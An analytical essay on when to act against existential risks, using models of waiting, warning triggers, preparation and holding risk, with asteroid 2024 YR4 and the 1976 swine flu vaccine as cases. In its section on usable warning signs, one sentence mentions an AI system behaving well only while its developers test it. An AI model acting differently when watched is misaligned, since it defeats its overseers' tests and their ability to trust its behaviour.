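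The hazard during the wait adds directly to total risk. If there is a 0.5% chance that the threat strikes before anyone learns whether it is high or low, the total risk of holding the plan rises from 2.8% to 3.3%. The risk of never acting rises to about 11.2%, while the risk of acting now stays at 10%, because carrying out the plan now avoids this hazard. Waiting is still by far the best policy, and would remain the best until the hazard reached about 7.4%. A hazard of 0.1% a year would take 77 years to reach that limit, but one of 1% a year would take less than eight. People who know roughly how long a study will take can use this limit to judge whether to wait for its result.

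A plan can become unusable during the wait if the experts who understand it retire or a new government cancels it. If there is a 70% chance that the news arrives in time and a 70% chance that the plan still works, both happen in only 49% of cases where the threat is high. Total risk, including the 0.5-point hazard, is then about 7.3%, and more than half of the gain from holding the plan is lost.

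The danger of losing the plan also creates pressure to use it early. In the timing model, where the hazard lasts forever, a yearly chance of losing the plan for good has the same effect as a yearly chance of catastrophe. If the yearly chance of loss is 1%, the threshold for acting rises from about 1% to almost 10%, and people should carry out the plan that was at 7.4% in year ten, although the threat has not changed. The model overstates this pressure, since people might rebuild a lost plan and the threat might fade. Still, officials who see their program decaying could reason this way in good faith, when paying for the upkeep would usually be much better.

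### Research without an end

There is always more to learn about an existential risk. In the running example, a hazard of 0.1% a year looks trivial next to a possible gain of 7.2 points, so people who think the answer may come next year will always want to wait one more year. Each delay would look reasonable, but after 77 years the accumulated hazard would have used up the entire gain.

In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) argues that every real decision involves gaps in knowledge, and that closing them has a "price of precaution", which includes the direct cost of the research, the risks the research itself creates, and the benefits people forgo by delaying. Courts and drug regulators limit these burdens with rules about how much evidence is enough. Such rules may be somewhat arbitrary, but at some point reaching a decision matters more than becoming more certain.

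With an existential risk, that reasoning seems to fail. If the possible harm is the end of everything valuable, it's hard to name anything more important than making sure. Each such risk would then take up all the time and money available. Munthe compares the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is a reason to go to church. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that existential risk scenarios have better evidence behind them than religious doctrines. Munthe answers that someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, which was the original question.

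One of the two ways out he considers is to identify an option that is "good enough", such as doing a moderate amount of research and then deciding. Further precaution after that becomes much harder to justify. But if "good enough" depends on what is at stake, an existential risk will raise the standard without limit, so he prefers an absolute standard. He concedes that nobody has yet worked out what it should be.

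The second solution rests on Munthe's claim that people are reluctant to begin a long project with no defined end and, once they have begun, keep finding reasons to continue. He therefore recommends fixing end-points and exit-points in advance, which may be somewhat arbitrary as long as they are reasonably well placed. He finds this solution slightly more promising than the first. For a saving throw, I think it is clearly better, because a ministry can adopt a deadline without first settling a dispute in moral philosophy.

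Munthe's black hole problem is less severe for a saving throw than for research in general. Delay risks the same kind of catastrophe that the research is meant to prevent, so avoiding delay matters as much as making sure. The timing model gives a date on which to stop, but it does not settle how much money to spend before then, so that part of the problem remains.

A deadline is also useful as a test of the research. Suppose the scientists believe they have a 10% chance each year of finding out whether the threat is high. If they were right, the chance of getting no answer in thirty years would be only about 4%. After thirty years without an answer, the people in charge should doubt the 10% estimate before granting an extension. They should then use the evidence they have to choose between acting now and never acting, and wait longer only if the plan itself is still getting safer.

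### Does faster progress shorten the danger?

If the hazard changes as technology advances, the speed of progress affects how much risk people run while they wait. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that, for state risk, slower progress is usually not safer, even if new technology is dangerous.

In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*), where *X* is the cumulative risk, or the hazard summed over all future time. Humanity passes through the same levels of technology whether progress is fast or slow, but faster progress means spending less time at each one. So if *X* is finite, speeding up lowers it, even if the hazard rises for a while. If *X* is infinite, catastrophe is certain at either speed. Stopping progress is the worst choice for long-term survival, because the hazard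 then stays at its present level forever, which makes a catastrophe certain.

This gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. While people are poor, they value that consumption more than the added safety. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard rises at first and later falls quickly enough to leave a chance of permanent survival.

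They illustrate this with a simulation in which the hazard today is about 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is roughly 65%. Suddenly gaining ten years' worth of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of hazard.

A hazard that falls by itself also removes the timing model's harshest consequence, that people must accept even a very risky plan because the alternative is certain ruin. If humanity has a 65% chance of surviving without any drastic plan, then a plan with a risk above 35% is worse than never acting, however long people wait.

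The conclusion about speed is weaker for transition risk, the risk from introducing new technologies. If introducing two technologies at once is exactly as dangerous as introducing them one after the other, speed does not change the total risk. If introducing them together is more dangerous, faster progress raises the total risk, and if it is less dangerous, faster progress lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can make it more likely that faster progress lowers the risk, but they still describe the effect of speed as ambiguous.

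They also warn that their stronger results depend on a government that balances safety and consumption sensibly, and that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. The chance of long-term survival can then fall from a positive number to zero. This seems to me the most serious limit on the result, since a government could easily speed up the profitable technologies without speeding up the protective ones.

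The same imbalance can arise between a threat and the plan against it. Suppose progress speeds up research on the plan, so that β doubles from 10% to 20% while the hazard stays at 0.1%. If the plan starts with a 20% risk, the right time to act would come after about 18 years instead of 30, and the total risk would fall from 3.9% to 2.3%. But if progress raises the hazard without speeding up the research, people will have to act sooner and with a more dangerous plan.

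## Choosing the warning signs and the threshold for acting

The calculations so far assume that people learn either the truth about the threat or nothing, but most real evidence falls somewhere in between. For example, a clinic reports one patient with a strange rash, and the health ministry has to decide whether that is enough to open the warehouse. The trigger is the evidence that people have agreed in advance will lead them to carry out the plan, and any trigger will sometimes be wrong.

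### What makes a sign usable

A sign is worth watching only if it appears more often when the threat is high than when it is low. Public anxiety about a disease is a poor sign because a popular film could also cause such anxiety. A laboratory-confirmed case of a disease that had disappeared is a very good sign because one almost never occurs unless the disease is back.

People who disagree about the threat should still be able to agree on whether the sign has appeared. Anyone can check for "two confirmed cases in different cities". If the sign is "a serious deterioration in the situation", ministers for and against acting can both claim that the wording supports them.

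The warning sign must also appear early enough for the plan to work. Deaths are easier to count than infections, but they come later, and by the time the count is convincing, the epidemic may have spread too far for the vaccine to stop it.

Finally, the sign should be hard to fake or explain away. A hostile government might fake a warning to provoke a rival into carrying out a harmful plan, and an AI system might behave well only while its developers are testing it. Explaining a sign away is probably the more common problem, because almost any single odd reading has an innocent explanation. Putting the trigger in writing beforehand helps, because an official who wants to dismiss a reading must then argue against the rule too.

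These requirements conflict. Early signs are usually ambiguous, and by the time a sign is beyond dispute, there may be little time left to act.

### Threats that give no sign

Some threats may go from harmless to catastrophic with nothing measurable in between. Holding a plan in reserve against such a threat is no better than never acting, so the only choice is whether to carry out the plan now or not at all.

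The absence of a warning sign can also mislead officials, who may well feel safer with each quiet year. If the sign would not appear even when the threat is high, its absence is no evidence of safety, and the chance that the threat is high stays at 20% however many years pass without it.

A threat can also arrive before anyone detects it. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 only after it had passed Earth at about 2.2 times the distance of the Moon, according to the conference abstracts in EPSC-DPS's *2024 YR4* (2025). If it had been on course to hit Earth on that pass, it would have hit before anyone reported it. Better telescopes can detect asteroids earlier, but it is much less clear what could detect a catastrophe that a few people were planning in secret.

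### The threshold for a final choice

Suppose people have one last chance to act and will learn nothing more before it passes. Let *p* be the chance, given all the evidence they have, that the threat is high. They should act when the risk of doing nothing is higher than the plan's own risk:

*pH* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *d*, which is the same as *p* > (*d* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*).

With *H* = 50%, *L* = 1% and *d* = 10%, the threshold is 9/49, or about 18.4%. People should therefore carry out the plan even if the odds are four to one that the threat is low. Using it when the threat is low raises the risk by 9 points, from 1% to 10%, but failing to use it when the threat is high leaves the risk 40 points higher, at 50% instead of 10%.

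A more dangerous plan needs stronger evidence. The threshold for acting is about 8% for a plan with a 5% risk of its own, 18.4% for one with a 10% risk, and 59% for one with a 30% risk. For the plan with a 10% risk, the threshold rises to 59% if its failure would be three times as bad as the threat, or to about 23% if the plan removes only 80% of the threat.

The threshold is no more exact than the estimates behind it. If the high threat could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, the threshold could range from 31% down to 11%. A good trigger therefore raises the probability well above the whole range of possible thresholds, so that people with different estimates would still make the same decision.

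The formula also assumes that this is the last chance to act. If better evidence will arrive while the plan can still work, the option value of waiting raises the threshold.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose that the warning misses 20% of high cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of low ones. Out of 1,000 threats like the one in the example, 200 would be high and 800 low. The alarm would sound for 160 of the high ones and 80 of the low ones. An alarm raises the chance of the high case from 20% to 67%, since 160 of the 240 alarms are real. Silence lowers it to about 5%, since 40 of the 760 silent cases are high. These figures fall on opposite sides of the 18.4% threshold, so people should act on an alarm and otherwise hold back.

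With perfect news and a 0.5% hazard during the wait, the total risk of holding the plan was 3.3%. With this faulty warning, it is 5.6%. Misses account for about 1.6 points of the increase and false alarms for about 0.7, although there are twice as many false alarms as misses. Holding the plan is still much better than acting now, which carries a 10% risk.

The same alarm would not be worth acting on if the threat were rare. If the chance of the high case were 1% instead of 20%, the alarm would raise it only to about 7.5%. To justify action, the alarm would have to sound falsely in fewer than about 3.6% of low cases. This is a serious problem for existential risks, because many people believe the high case is rare, and nobody has seen enough catastrophes to measure a false-alarm rate that small.

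Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If an instrument has a 10% chance of a false alarm each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 65%. A government that acted on the first alarm would probably carry out the plan when the threat was low.

A second sign can help. Suppose it is as good as the first and their errors are independent. In the running example, people should act if either sign appears, which lowers total risk to about 5.0%. Against the 1% threat, they should act only on both signs, which together raise the chance of the high case to 39%. But errors are often not independent. Two laboratories that use the same faulty test kit will make the same mistake, so their agreement adds very little.

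### A trigger set too low or too high

Often the sign is a quantity, such as the number of suspicious cases in a week, and somebody has to decide how high it must go before people act. These invented figures show three settings of the same instrument in the running example:

| Trigger | High cases missed | False alarms in low cases | Needless catastrophe from the plan | Catastrophe from a missed threat | Total risk |
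|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 32% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| Middle | 20% | 10% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| High | 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 5.0% | 7.4% |

The low trigger catches almost every real threat, but there is a 2.6% chance that the plan causes a catastrophe when the threat was low. The high trigger almost eliminates needless catastrophes, yet it is the worst of the three because it misses half of the high threats. Some of those misses may only be delays, since a number of cases that climbs week by week will eventually reach the high trigger, though perhaps too late for the plan to work.

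Officials may still prefer a high threshold, because the public will know whom to blame if a minister's order causes a disaster but may be slower to blame anyone for failing to prevent one. This is a reason to set the threshold before a crisis, when nobody yet knows which mistake they will have to answer for.

### How lead time limits the choice

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which the plan still works. Suppose a much better sign misses only 2% of high cases and gives a false alarm in only 1% of low ones, but arrives early enough only half the time. Waiting for it would result in a total risk of 7.4%, compared with 5.6% for the cruder sign that always comes in time. The better sign would have to arrive in time in at least 73% of high cases to be worth waiting for.

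Arguing also uses up lead time. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas et al., 2019) describes a fictional asteroid threat from a planetary defence exercise. In the scenario, spacecraft sent to ram the asteroid accidentally broke it up, and the controversy over using nuclear devices was not resolved in time to send any. A plan that takes five years to build and two years to approve needs seven years of warning, unless people do some of that work before the warning comes.

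### Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the agreed thresholds

Asteroid defence has had written triggers for years. Two bodies set up in 2014 on United Nations recommendations share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) gathers observations and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that would plan a response. Their thresholds appear in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

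| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | No limit given |
| Start planning possible space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |

IAWN and SMPAG describe the 1% figure as a compromise between being alarmist and warning too late. They also wanted a number that governments and ordinary people could understand. The 20-metre limit reflects the surprising damage that an object about 18 metres across caused at Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

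A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and within a day the monitoring centres had identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. At the end of January the probability passed 1%, and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued the first warning in its history. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. An impact would not have threatened humanity as a whole, but it could have caused blast damage up to 50 km away.

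The size estimate was awkward because it straddled the 50-metre threshold for planning missions. The James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid at about 60 metres, with a 92% chance that it was over 50, but not until late March 2025, when the danger to Earth had already passed.

IAWN also told governments that ground-based telescopes could follow the asteroid until about early April 2025 and would then lose it until June 2028. It said the probability of impact might climb to a couple of tens of percent by April, but would more likely fall back below 1%. At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN (2025) agreed to issue another notice if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view.

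Over the next two weeks the probability rose to about 3%, which was to be expected, although it looked alarming. Counting the pull of its gravity, Earth is a target about 16,400 km wide. If the asteroid's possible paths were spread evenly over a band 1.3 million km wide, the chance of a hit would be about 1.3%. If better observations narrowed the band to 550,000 km and Earth were still inside it, the chance would rise to 3%, even though the asteroid had not changed course. As the band narrows further, Earth usually falls outside it. An official would have been wrong to treat the rise from 1.3% to 3% as a trend, because there was still a 97% chance that the asteroid would miss.

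Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, recount how astronomers settled the question. A full moon stopped all observations for about a week in February. When observations resumed, only the larger telescopes could see the asteroid, so the network coordinated observing time among them. The new measurements lowered the probability of impact from its peak on 18 February to below 1% two days later. On 24 February, with the probability at 0.004%, IAWN (2025) gave the all-clear.

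For an asteroid, the threshold formula simplifies to roughly *d*, the plan's own risk, because the chance of impact is close to either 100% or zero once the orbit is known well enough. When the estimated chance of impact peaked at 3%, a deflection with a 1% chance of doing equal harm would have passed the test for a final choice. But the choice was far from final, since better observations were days away, the impact was almost eight years off, and nobody had a spacecraft ready.

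A smaller asteroid might have left the question open for years. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, calculated that a 10-metre object on the same orbit would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1%. Only the Webb telescope could then have ruled out the impact before the asteroid came back.

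### The Moon and the dates for deciding

As the danger to Earth disappeared, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to about 4%. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (Wiegert, Brown and colleagues, 2025) estimated that such an impact could throw up to 100 million kilograms of rock off the Moon. In an unlucky case, with an overall probability of about 1%, satellites near Earth could receive years' worth of small meteoroid strikes within days. The 2017 warning thresholds were justified by damage on the ground, so they gave little guidance on this threat. Wiegert and colleagues argued for extending planetary defence to the space around the Moon.

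*Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many launch windows, including some that would suit a deflection. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) later took into account the time needed to build the spacecraft. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, they therefore concluded in August 2025 that deflecting the asteroid was already impractical, more than seven years before the possible impact.

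The best time to push the asteroid would have been November 2028, when it passed closest to the Sun. Even in the worst case, changing its speed by 0.22 centimetres per second would then have been enough to make it miss the Moon. Fifty days before impact, the change needed would have been about 1,400 times as large, enough to risk breaking the asteroid apart. A spacecraft sent to ram it in November 2028 would have had to launch by about July 2028. Engineers did not know the asteroid's mass well enough to design the mission safely, and there was no time to send a scout first. Deflecting it with a nuclear device would have required a launch in late 2028, about three years away, but a suitable spacecraft normally takes at least five years to build.

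That left the more drastic option of breaking the asteroid into small, widely scattered pieces. Barbee and colleagues found launch opportunities for this between late 2029 and April 2032. The gentler plan would have become impossible first, so waiting too long for certainty would have left only more drastic methods.

| Decision or opportunity | Date |
|---|---|
| Start building a scout and an impactor, in the earliest campaign | Late 2025 |
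| Try to observe the asteroid with the Webb telescope | February 2026 |
| Divert the Psyche or OSIRIS-APEX spacecraft to inspect it | Mid-2026 to mid-2027 |
| See it again from the ground | June 2028 |
| Last launch to break it up by ramming | April 2032 |

Waiting for the ground telescopes would have left less than four years until the last launch in April 2032. The earliest campaign allowed about four and a half years to build the impactor. But starting in late 2025 would have meant spending heavily to guard against an event with a 4% chance, and diverting an existing spacecraft would have sacrificed its main mission. Barbee and colleagues suggested starting development with planned exit points, so that engineers could stop or find another use for the work if the danger passed.

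The Webb observations removed the need to choose. In February 2026 the telescope detected the asteroid when it was fainter than any near-Earth object detected before. De Wit and colleagues calculated that it would pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. On 5 March, NASA (2026) announced that the chance of impact had fallen from 4.3% to zero. Barbee and colleagues had expected these observations to shift the probability a good deal without settling the matter. Instead, the observations ruled out an impact two years before telescopes on the ground could have done so, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a space mission.

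The answer may even have been in an archive already. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, reported possible images of the asteroid from 2016 that gave a very similar distance from the Moon and would also have ruled out the impact. Old images had ended an earlier scare over Apophis, a much larger asteroid whose chance of hitting Earth reached almost 3% in late 2004. It is worth checking whether existing data contain the missing sign before spending money on a drastic plan.

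### Why asteroids are the easy case

Gravity determines an asteroid's path almost completely, so astronomers can use a few weeks of measurements to predict where it will be years later. Three centres calculated the chance of impact for 2024 YR4, and their results agreed closely. Astronomers also knew when the next good evidence would arrive, so they could work out what they would lose with each month of waiting. Building a spacecraft to deflect an asteroid also doesn't change the asteroid's path or make it harder to observe.

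Most other existential threats have none of these advantages. Experts' estimates of the size of the threat differ by large factors, and nobody can say when a decisive observation will come. A climate tipping point may be hard to recognise until the climate has passed it. People who pose a threat may conceal the signs, or respond to the plan in ways that change the threat. A rival state might also dispute the reading of the signs, whereas it could check an asteroid warning with its own telescopes.

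Even in asteroid defence, the 2017 thresholds cover warning, planning and preparation on the ground but set no probability at which anyone should launch a mission. Participants in a fictional scenario, *Planetary Defense Conference Exercise 2017* (2017), recommended studying possible missions at a 1% chance of impact but not starting real preparations. Yet with 2024 YR4, the earliest campaign would have had to start at 4%, far below the level at which most people would consider the danger real.

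## How far to prepare, and the danger of holding the means

The earliest campaign against the asteroid 2024 YR4 would have had to start when the chance of impact was 4%, because nobody had a suitable spacecraft ready. With one already in storage, governments could have waited for better evidence. But a finished spacecraft costs money to build and maintain, and if it carries a nuclear device, somebody has to guard it for as long as it exists. More preparation lets people act on a later warning, but it also leaves them with something more dangerous to look after in the meantime.

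### From a paper study to a system ready for use

Preparation usually begins with a paper study of which measures might work and how long each would take. *The Deflector Selector* (2018) presents a computer model that matches imaginary asteroids with the technologies that could deflect them. Developing and testing every proposed technology would be prohibitively expensive, but a technology is useless if it takes longer to develop than the warning lasts. A study like this costs little and helps governments choose which technologies to develop.

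Research then fills the gaps the study found, and tests show whether the plan works. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, in the first full-scale test of deflection by collision. After testing, a government can build the equipment and store it, as the health ministry does with its vaccine. It can also keep it in position with a crew on duty, ready for immediate use.

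Equipment built for another purpose can sometimes save years. *Overview of Hayabusa2 extended mission's flyby of Near-Earth Asteroid (98943) Torifune* (2026) describes sending a ten-year-old Japanese spacecraft close past an asteroid, partly to demonstrate how an existing spacecraft could intercept a dangerous asteroid. In an emergency, engineers might not be able to build and launch a new spacecraft in time. A scientific probe already in flight also adds hardly any holding risk, which is the chance that a prepared but unused plan leads to catastrophe through accident, theft or misuse.

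The following invented figures extend the running example, with its faulty warning and its 0.5% hazard during the wait, to different degrees of preparation:

| Degree of preparation | Time from warning to use | Chance of being ready in time | Holding risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Too long | 0% | 0 | 11.2% |
| Paper study | 10 years | 10% | Almost 0 | 10.7% |
| Research | 6 years | 40% | 0.1 points | 9.1% |
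| Tested prototype | 3 years | 70% | 0.2 points | 7.5% |
| Stockpile | 6 months | 100% | 0.5 points | 6.1% |
| Ready for immediate use | A few days | 100% | 2.0 points | 7.6% |

If holding the means carried no risk, a plan that is always ready in time would cut total risk from 11.2% to 5.6%, so ten more percentage points of readiness would lower total risk by a little under 0.6 points. Moving from a tested prototype to a stockpile removes about 1.7 points of risk and adds only 0.3 points of holding risk. Moving on to immediate readiness adds another 1.5 points of holding risk with no benefit, because every warning in this example leaves at least six months. Total risk is therefore slightly higher with a system that can act within days than with a prototype that needs three years.

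A government should prepare no further than the expected lead time requires. Cost is a reason to stop even earlier, because each step tends to cost more than the one before, a stockpile needs upkeep, and a permanent crew needs wages. If ordinary prevention would reduce total risk more for the same money, the government should fund that instead.

### How short the warning could be

The average lead time is a poor guide to how far to prepare. If half of warnings come ten years ahead and half come one month ahead, the average is about five years, but a plan that takes five years to complete will be late half the time. In the running example, immediate readiness is worth its extra holding risk if the stockpile would arrive too late in more than about 27% of alarms.

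Warning times for asteroid impacts can vary widely. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) simulates how early a new telescope in Chile would discover asteroids on course to hit Earth. The median warning for large asteroids is a little over three years, but one in ten of them would be discovered less than two months before impact. The median is about three and a half months for asteroids of 50 to 140 metres and less than a month for smaller ones.

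Nobody could build a deflection mission in three and a half months. Chabot (2025), in *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense*, expects roughly half of all 50-metre near-Earth asteroids to remain undiscovered even after the planned surveys. She wants space agencies to practise sending a spacecraft past an asteroid at short notice, because a flyby may be the only close look they get at a threatening one.

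The parts of a plan need not all be equally prepared. A scout, for example, is worth having ready because it can do very little harm. A government can keep its sensors and scouts ready for immediate use, train the staff, and settle in advance who pays, while leaving the dangerous part as a tested design. This shortens the delay after a warning without adding much to the risk of holding the means. The approach fails if the dangerous part is also the slowest to build, as the spacecraft to carry a nuclear device would have been with 2024 YR4.

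### How an unused plan can do harm

Accidents become possible once testing begins. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) discusses missions to Apophis, a large asteroid that caused a scare in 2004 and will pass very close to Earth in 2029. Its path contains several "keyholes", small regions where Earth's gravity would bend the asteroid's orbit towards a later collision. A spacecraft that hit Apophis by mistake could push it into a keyhole and create an emergency.

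The danger of theft depends on what thieves could do with what they stole. They could not start a smallpox epidemic with smallpox vaccine, because it contains a different and much milder virus, but if they stole a nuclear device meant for an asteroid, they would have a nuclear weapon. The lawful owner may also misuse the plan, perhaps after a coup or an election, and locks and guards would not prevent that.

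For some plans, the equipment is easy to obtain and the hard part is knowing that the method works. The paper study is then the most dangerous step, although it is the cheapest. Even if a government stops before building anything, it has already taken on most of the risk of holding the means. A government therefore has to decide what to keep secret before the research starts, because no one can guard or withdraw the results once they are published.

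Rivals add a risk even if the plan is never carried out. They cannot be sure what its owners intend, and if the equipment could be used within days, they have little time to find out. They may build the same thing, or attack it. Sharing the plan might reassure them, but it would also give them the means to carry it out. The Aerospace Corporation (2018), an American research organization, describes this difficulty in asteroid defence. The United States could deal with an asteroid alone or let an international agency coordinate the response, but one concern about cooperating is that foreign states could misuse the technology.

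Suppose these dangers together add 0.5 percentage points of risk in the running example, the figure the table gives for a stockpile. The total risk of holding the plan then rises from 5.6% to 6.1%, still far below the 10% risk of acting now. Acting now would be better only if these dangers added more than about 4.4 points.

That margin is smaller for a more dangerous plan. If the plan's own risk were 20% instead of 10%, nobody should carry it out now, so the alternative to holding it would be never to prepare it. People would then be better off without the plan if holding it added more than about 3.3 percentage points of risk.

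The margin also shrinks over time. At 0.1% a year, the risk from holding the means adds up to 0.5 points in about five years. If the threat could also strike at 0.1% a year during the wait, the two risks together would cancel the whole advantage over acting now in about 26 years. A plan that was worth storing when it was new may therefore not be worth keeping decades later.

One point of holding risk is also about as bad as four points of the plan's own risk, because holding risk is present in every case, while people with the faulty warning carry out the plan in only 24% of cases. Designers should therefore prefer a plan that is somewhat riskier to use if it is much safer to store.

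### The asteroid deflection dilemma

The best-known argument against building the means for a drastic plan in advance is about asteroids. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that the means to deflect asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push a harmless one toward it. They conceded that the latter is harder, though not by orders of magnitude.

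Sagan called this the "asteroid deflection dilemma". According to *Skeptic* magazine, he compared it to the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve public health. The marsh had also protected them from their enemies, who then wiped them out.

Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe hits Earth about once every 500,000 years. That made the odds against one in the 21st century about 5,000 to 1. They guessed that such an impact would kill 1.5 billion people, which averages 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about 3 million a year from smoking.

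To illustrate the danger of misuse, they used the asteroid 1991 OA. They and two colleagues calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could turn it towards Earth in 2070. Of the hundred or so large asteroids known when they wrote, only about one a century would pass close enough for this. But they thought about 2,000 existed, and if astronomers found them all, a suitable one would pass roughly every five years. The survey that protects humanity would therefore also identify possible weapons.

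Sagan and Ostro still supported the survey, which would cost about $300 million. They opposed building the means to deflect asteroids before anyone had found a threatening one, since they expected many decades of warning and thought later technology would be cheaper and safer. They also expected any nation with such an arsenal to alarm the rest of the world.

They gave no probability for misuse, which they called "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. This is the weakest point in the argument, but the argument doesn't require an exact figure. Even a perfect defence could remove only a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. It would therefore make humanity safer only if its builders kept the chance of a deliberate or accidental impact below 1 in 5,000 for a hundred years, through every change of government, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that they had.

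The natural risk also looks smaller now. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, too, estimate that an asteroid over a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, but they report that astronomers have probably found well over 90% of such objects. If none of the known ones will hit Earth this century, the remaining risk for the century is below 1 in 50,000, so a standing arsenal would have even less risk to remove.

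Sagan and Ostro's assumption of a long warning is doubtful for other objects. Byers and Boley estimate that astronomers have found only about 30% of the asteroids between 140 metres and a kilometre wide. Asteroids of this size could devastate a region but would not end humanity. Judging by the Rubin simulation, many would come with a warning of a few years or less. Sagan and Ostro made an exception for comets from the outer solar system, which may account for a quarter of the serious impact hazard and give only a few months' notice. Only a system ready for immediate use could stop one, but they judged that an adequate system was probably beyond civilization's means and would create even less acceptable risks.

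Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that hardly anyone would want such a weapon. An asteroid destroys friends along with enemies, works only once, and is hard to hide. It would take months to arrive, and the conflict might be over by then. Founders Pledge cites a study by the research organization RAND, which concluded that asteroid weapons might be "of only academic interest" to countries that already have nuclear arsenals. A cult that wanted to kill everyone could find cheaper ways to do it.

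Founders Pledge also argues that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss Earth, in any direction, while an attacker has to hit a small target from a great distance and keep correcting the course. If both sides have the technology, the defender can push the asteroid away again.

These replies make deliberate misuse by a state look very unlikely, but they leave gaps. Founders Pledge admits that military bureaucracies have sometimes pursued weapons of mass destruction with little military use, such as the Soviet Union's "strategic" biological weapons. A weapon's uselessness also doesn't prevent accidents. And the defender can push the asteroid back only if somebody besides the attacker has the means, and Sagan and Ostro thought it unrealistic to rely on that. In *The Precipice*, Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but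 still thinks it may be a bigger risk than a natural one.

We can decide how far to prepare without knowing which of these two tiny numbers is larger. For asteroids big enough to threaten civilization, the survey provides most of the benefit and is almost riskless to have, and we lose little by waiting to build the rest. For smaller ones, a spacecraft that rams its target may be enough, and it is much less dangerous to keep than a store of nuclear devices. The argument supports going about as far as a test such as DART, without building a launch-ready fleet afterward.

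### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In 1976, US health officials had to choose between using a vaccine and storing it. That winter, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One of them died, and blood tests showed that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers. Investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities.

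On 10 March a committee of experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). According to the chapter *Sencer Decides* in Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but none argued for a number in the meeting. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government should switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine, but nobody answered him.

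Part of the decision was urgent, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. But nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate people in the summer. David Sencer, the CDC's director, combined manufacture and vaccination in a single proposal with a two-week deadline, and President Ford accepted it. A colleague had warned Sencer how a stockpile would look if people died: "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator".

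By June there had been no second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg describe in *Field Trials* how Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, then argued for holding back the swine flu vaccine. He wanted local volunteers trained so well that they could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two of the signal. CDC officials answered that a vaccination campaign would take two to three months and immunity another two weeks, while the virus could spread across the country in less than two months. The advisers sided with the CDC.

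Vaccination began in the autumn. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the program reached 45 million people in ten weeks, on a budget of $137 million. The pandemic never came, and in December officials suspended the program because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, seemed to be more common than expected among vaccinated people.

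The program's pace gives some support to the CDC's objection. At 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have taken about 47 weeks. People would surely have come forward faster in a real pandemic, and one state official told Neustadt and Fineberg that six weeks would have been enough to vaccinate the whole state. Still, without Sabin's volunteers, stockpiled vaccine might well have reached most of the country too late.

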